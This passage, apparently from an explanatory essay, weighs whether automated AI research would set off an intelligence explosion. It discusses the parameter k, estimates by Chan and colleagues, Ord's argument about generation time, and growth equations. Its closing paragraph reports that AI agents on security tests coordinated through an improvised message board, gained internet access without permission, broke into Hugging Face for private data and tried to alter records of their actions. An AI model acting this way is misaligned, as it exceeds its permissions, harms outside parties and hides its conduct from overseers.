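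k can also rise for the simpler reason that AI takes over more of the work, as it does in the model with interchangeable labour. A sceptic who expects k to stay below one therefore has to argue either that r is too low or that experiments and other bottlenecks will keep s down.

### If AI does all the research

The opposite argument is that AI will soon do all AI research, so an intelligence explosion will follow. Like Good's original argument, it omits the premise that k will be above one when AI takes over the research. Otherwise, full automation produces only a temporary burst of progress.

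A huge AI workforce doesn't establish the value of k. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, per day. In tests, AI agents generated about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that AI as capable as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems. The estimate helps predict the size of the initial jump, but k depends on how much more research a better AI would do.

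Chan and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, do try to supply the premise. In their account, better AI adds to the research workforce, which then produces still better AI. They assume that once AI does all the research, the workforce grows in proportion to software quality, so k equals r.

For r, they rely on a 2025 study of three areas of AI research by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but its 90 percent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last lies entirely above one.

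Chan and colleagues use the average estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if nothing else held it back. Each doubling of software quality would take about 76 percent as long as the previous one. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress after about 17 months would be ten times as fast as it is now.

This timetable depends on an unusually high λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most one. With λ = 0.7 and the same r, each doubling of software would take 87 percent as long as the last, and progress would need about 32 months to become ten times as fast. By then, software would have improved about 130,000-fold, compared with about 370-fold in the original calculation, so progress would be more likely to reach a limit before becoming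 ten times as fast. But the calculation starts at today's pace and leaves out any jump from the new AI workforce, so it could understate the early speed.

The estimates of r also measure how efficiently laboratories train models. The number of AI researchers a laboratory can employ depends more directly on how efficiently it can run trained models, and the returns to research on running models might be different. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

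They discuss four frictions that could prevent an explosion, counting computing power and data as one. The table lists those two separately.

| Possible obstacle | What Chan and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | They would not prevent an explosion, according to limited data and simplified models. |
| Computing power for experiments | The evidence is mixed, and it is unclear whether experiments must grow along with the largest models. |
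| Training data | The problem varies by field, and AI research has the advantage that agents can quickly test many changes. |
| Tasks that are hard to automate | They need not prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough, but the evidence is indirect. |
| Slow processes, such as training runs | There is no direct evidence of how much they would limit progress. |

The evidence on hard-to-automate tasks is indirect partly because it comes from a model in which AI automates both software and hardware research. An explosion driven by software alone would lack those hardware improvements.

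Chan and colleagues conclude that there is a "coherent pathway" to an explosion consistent with the evidence, a weaker claim than saying that one is likely. They don't give a probability for an explosion. They call for urgent preparation because of the size of the stakes as well as the evidence.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the simplest continuous model, if k stays fixed at any value above one, algorithmic efficiency reaches infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this in reality, but some authors reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for models with this property. Ord shows that a k above one isn't enough to produce this property.

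The continuous model assumes that every improvement immediately helps produce the next. In practice, researchers have to run experiments and train a new model before they can use it. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time. If a round must take at least a week, only a finite number of rounds can happen by any given date, so their finite gains can't add up to infinity.

Suppose k is 1.2 and AI improves by 10 percent in the first round. It then improves by 12 percent in the second and 14.4 percent in the third. If every round takes a year, AI is about 9.5 times as good after ten years. Its growth keeps accelerating, but its capability never becomes infinite.

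To reach infinity in finite time, the loop would have to complete an unlimited number of rounds by a fixed date. This is possible if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. If the first takes one year and each takes half as long as the one before, the total time is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 2 years.

But if the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, the total time grows without limit. The time per round approaches zero in both cases, but only in the first does it shrink fast enough to keep the total finite. If the rounds shorten that quickly, adding the same amount in every round would be enough for unlimited growth in a finite time.

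Yudkowsky's example of engineers running on their own computers meets the k-below-one condition because the times keep halving, from 18 months to 9 to 4.5. Real chip factories couldn't keep up with that pace. Ord thinks other loops would also reach a minimum time. AI might need only seconds to rewrite the software tools around a model, but designing a better initial training process takes months, and developing a new way to manufacture chips takes decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they would probably soon run out of improvements.

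Ord therefore thinks it plausible that growth will accelerate while AI shortens the rounds, settle at a fast exponential rate once the rounds can't get much shorter, and slow as AI approaches some limit.

Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching infinity in a continuous model. Ord's example is

Ȧ = A log A.

Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of log A (the natural logarithm), which rises as A rises, so growth is faster than exponential. To see why A stays finite, let L stand for log A. L changes at a rate equal to the growth rate of A, which is L itself, so L grows exponentially. An exponential is finite at every moment, so A is too.

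The table compares this equation with Ȧ = A^1.1, which does reach infinity. Both start with A at 2.

| Time | A if Ȧ = A log A | A if Ȧ = A^1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 168 | 22 |
| 3 | 1.1 million | 97 |
| 9 | about 10^2439 | about 6 × 10^14 |
| 9.33 | still finite | infinite |

k is above one throughout both examples. In the first it falls towards one as A grows, while in the second it stays constant. Yet for almost the entire period, the equation that never reaches infinity produces much faster growth. For people who had to live through the change, whether the curve eventually reached infinity would matter much less than how quickly it rose in the first few years.

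Measuring k over a short period can't show which kind of growth is under way, because the outcome depends on what happens at much higher levels of A. Ord would count a value of k above one as limited evidence for an explosion. He would also want to know how k was changing and how far the generation time could fall. He suggests that governments could require laboratories to report their generation times.

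A measure of an AI system's ability might reach infinity without the system having unlimited intelligence. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes would be infinite once the system stopped making mistakes on the tasks in the test, though it could still be worse than a person at everything else.

### Speed and danger without an explosion

Even if the sceptics are right that there will be no explosion, AI progress could still become much faster. Ord gives the example of AI making research ten times as fast without changing the shape of its growth curve. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the old pace, along with many of the dangers of an explosion. In his Interconnects essay, Lambert doubts there will be an explosion but still expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years.

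An explosion could also have less effect on the outside world than the growth of A suggests. AI might far surpass people in mathematics and computer security long before it did so in other fields. New technologies would still need physical experiments, materials and sometimes regulatory approval. An explosion also wouldn't have to end badly, and Yudkowsky thinks the outcome would depend on the AI's goals.

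Some dangers increase with the speed of AI progress. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that helps people design both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient, so faster design could help attackers more than defenders. A rapid advance could also turn a country's small military lead into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent this. Slower progress would leave more time to prepare.

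Other dangers can arise at any value of k, even without acceleration. As AI takes over more of the research, people have fewer opportunities to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. An AI system with harmful goals could pass them on to the systems it helps build.

AI systems have already escaped human control in a limited way while k was, on most current estimates, still below one. In July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a set of computer-security tests to complete separately. Agents communicated through an improvised message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information. They also tried to alter the records of their actions.
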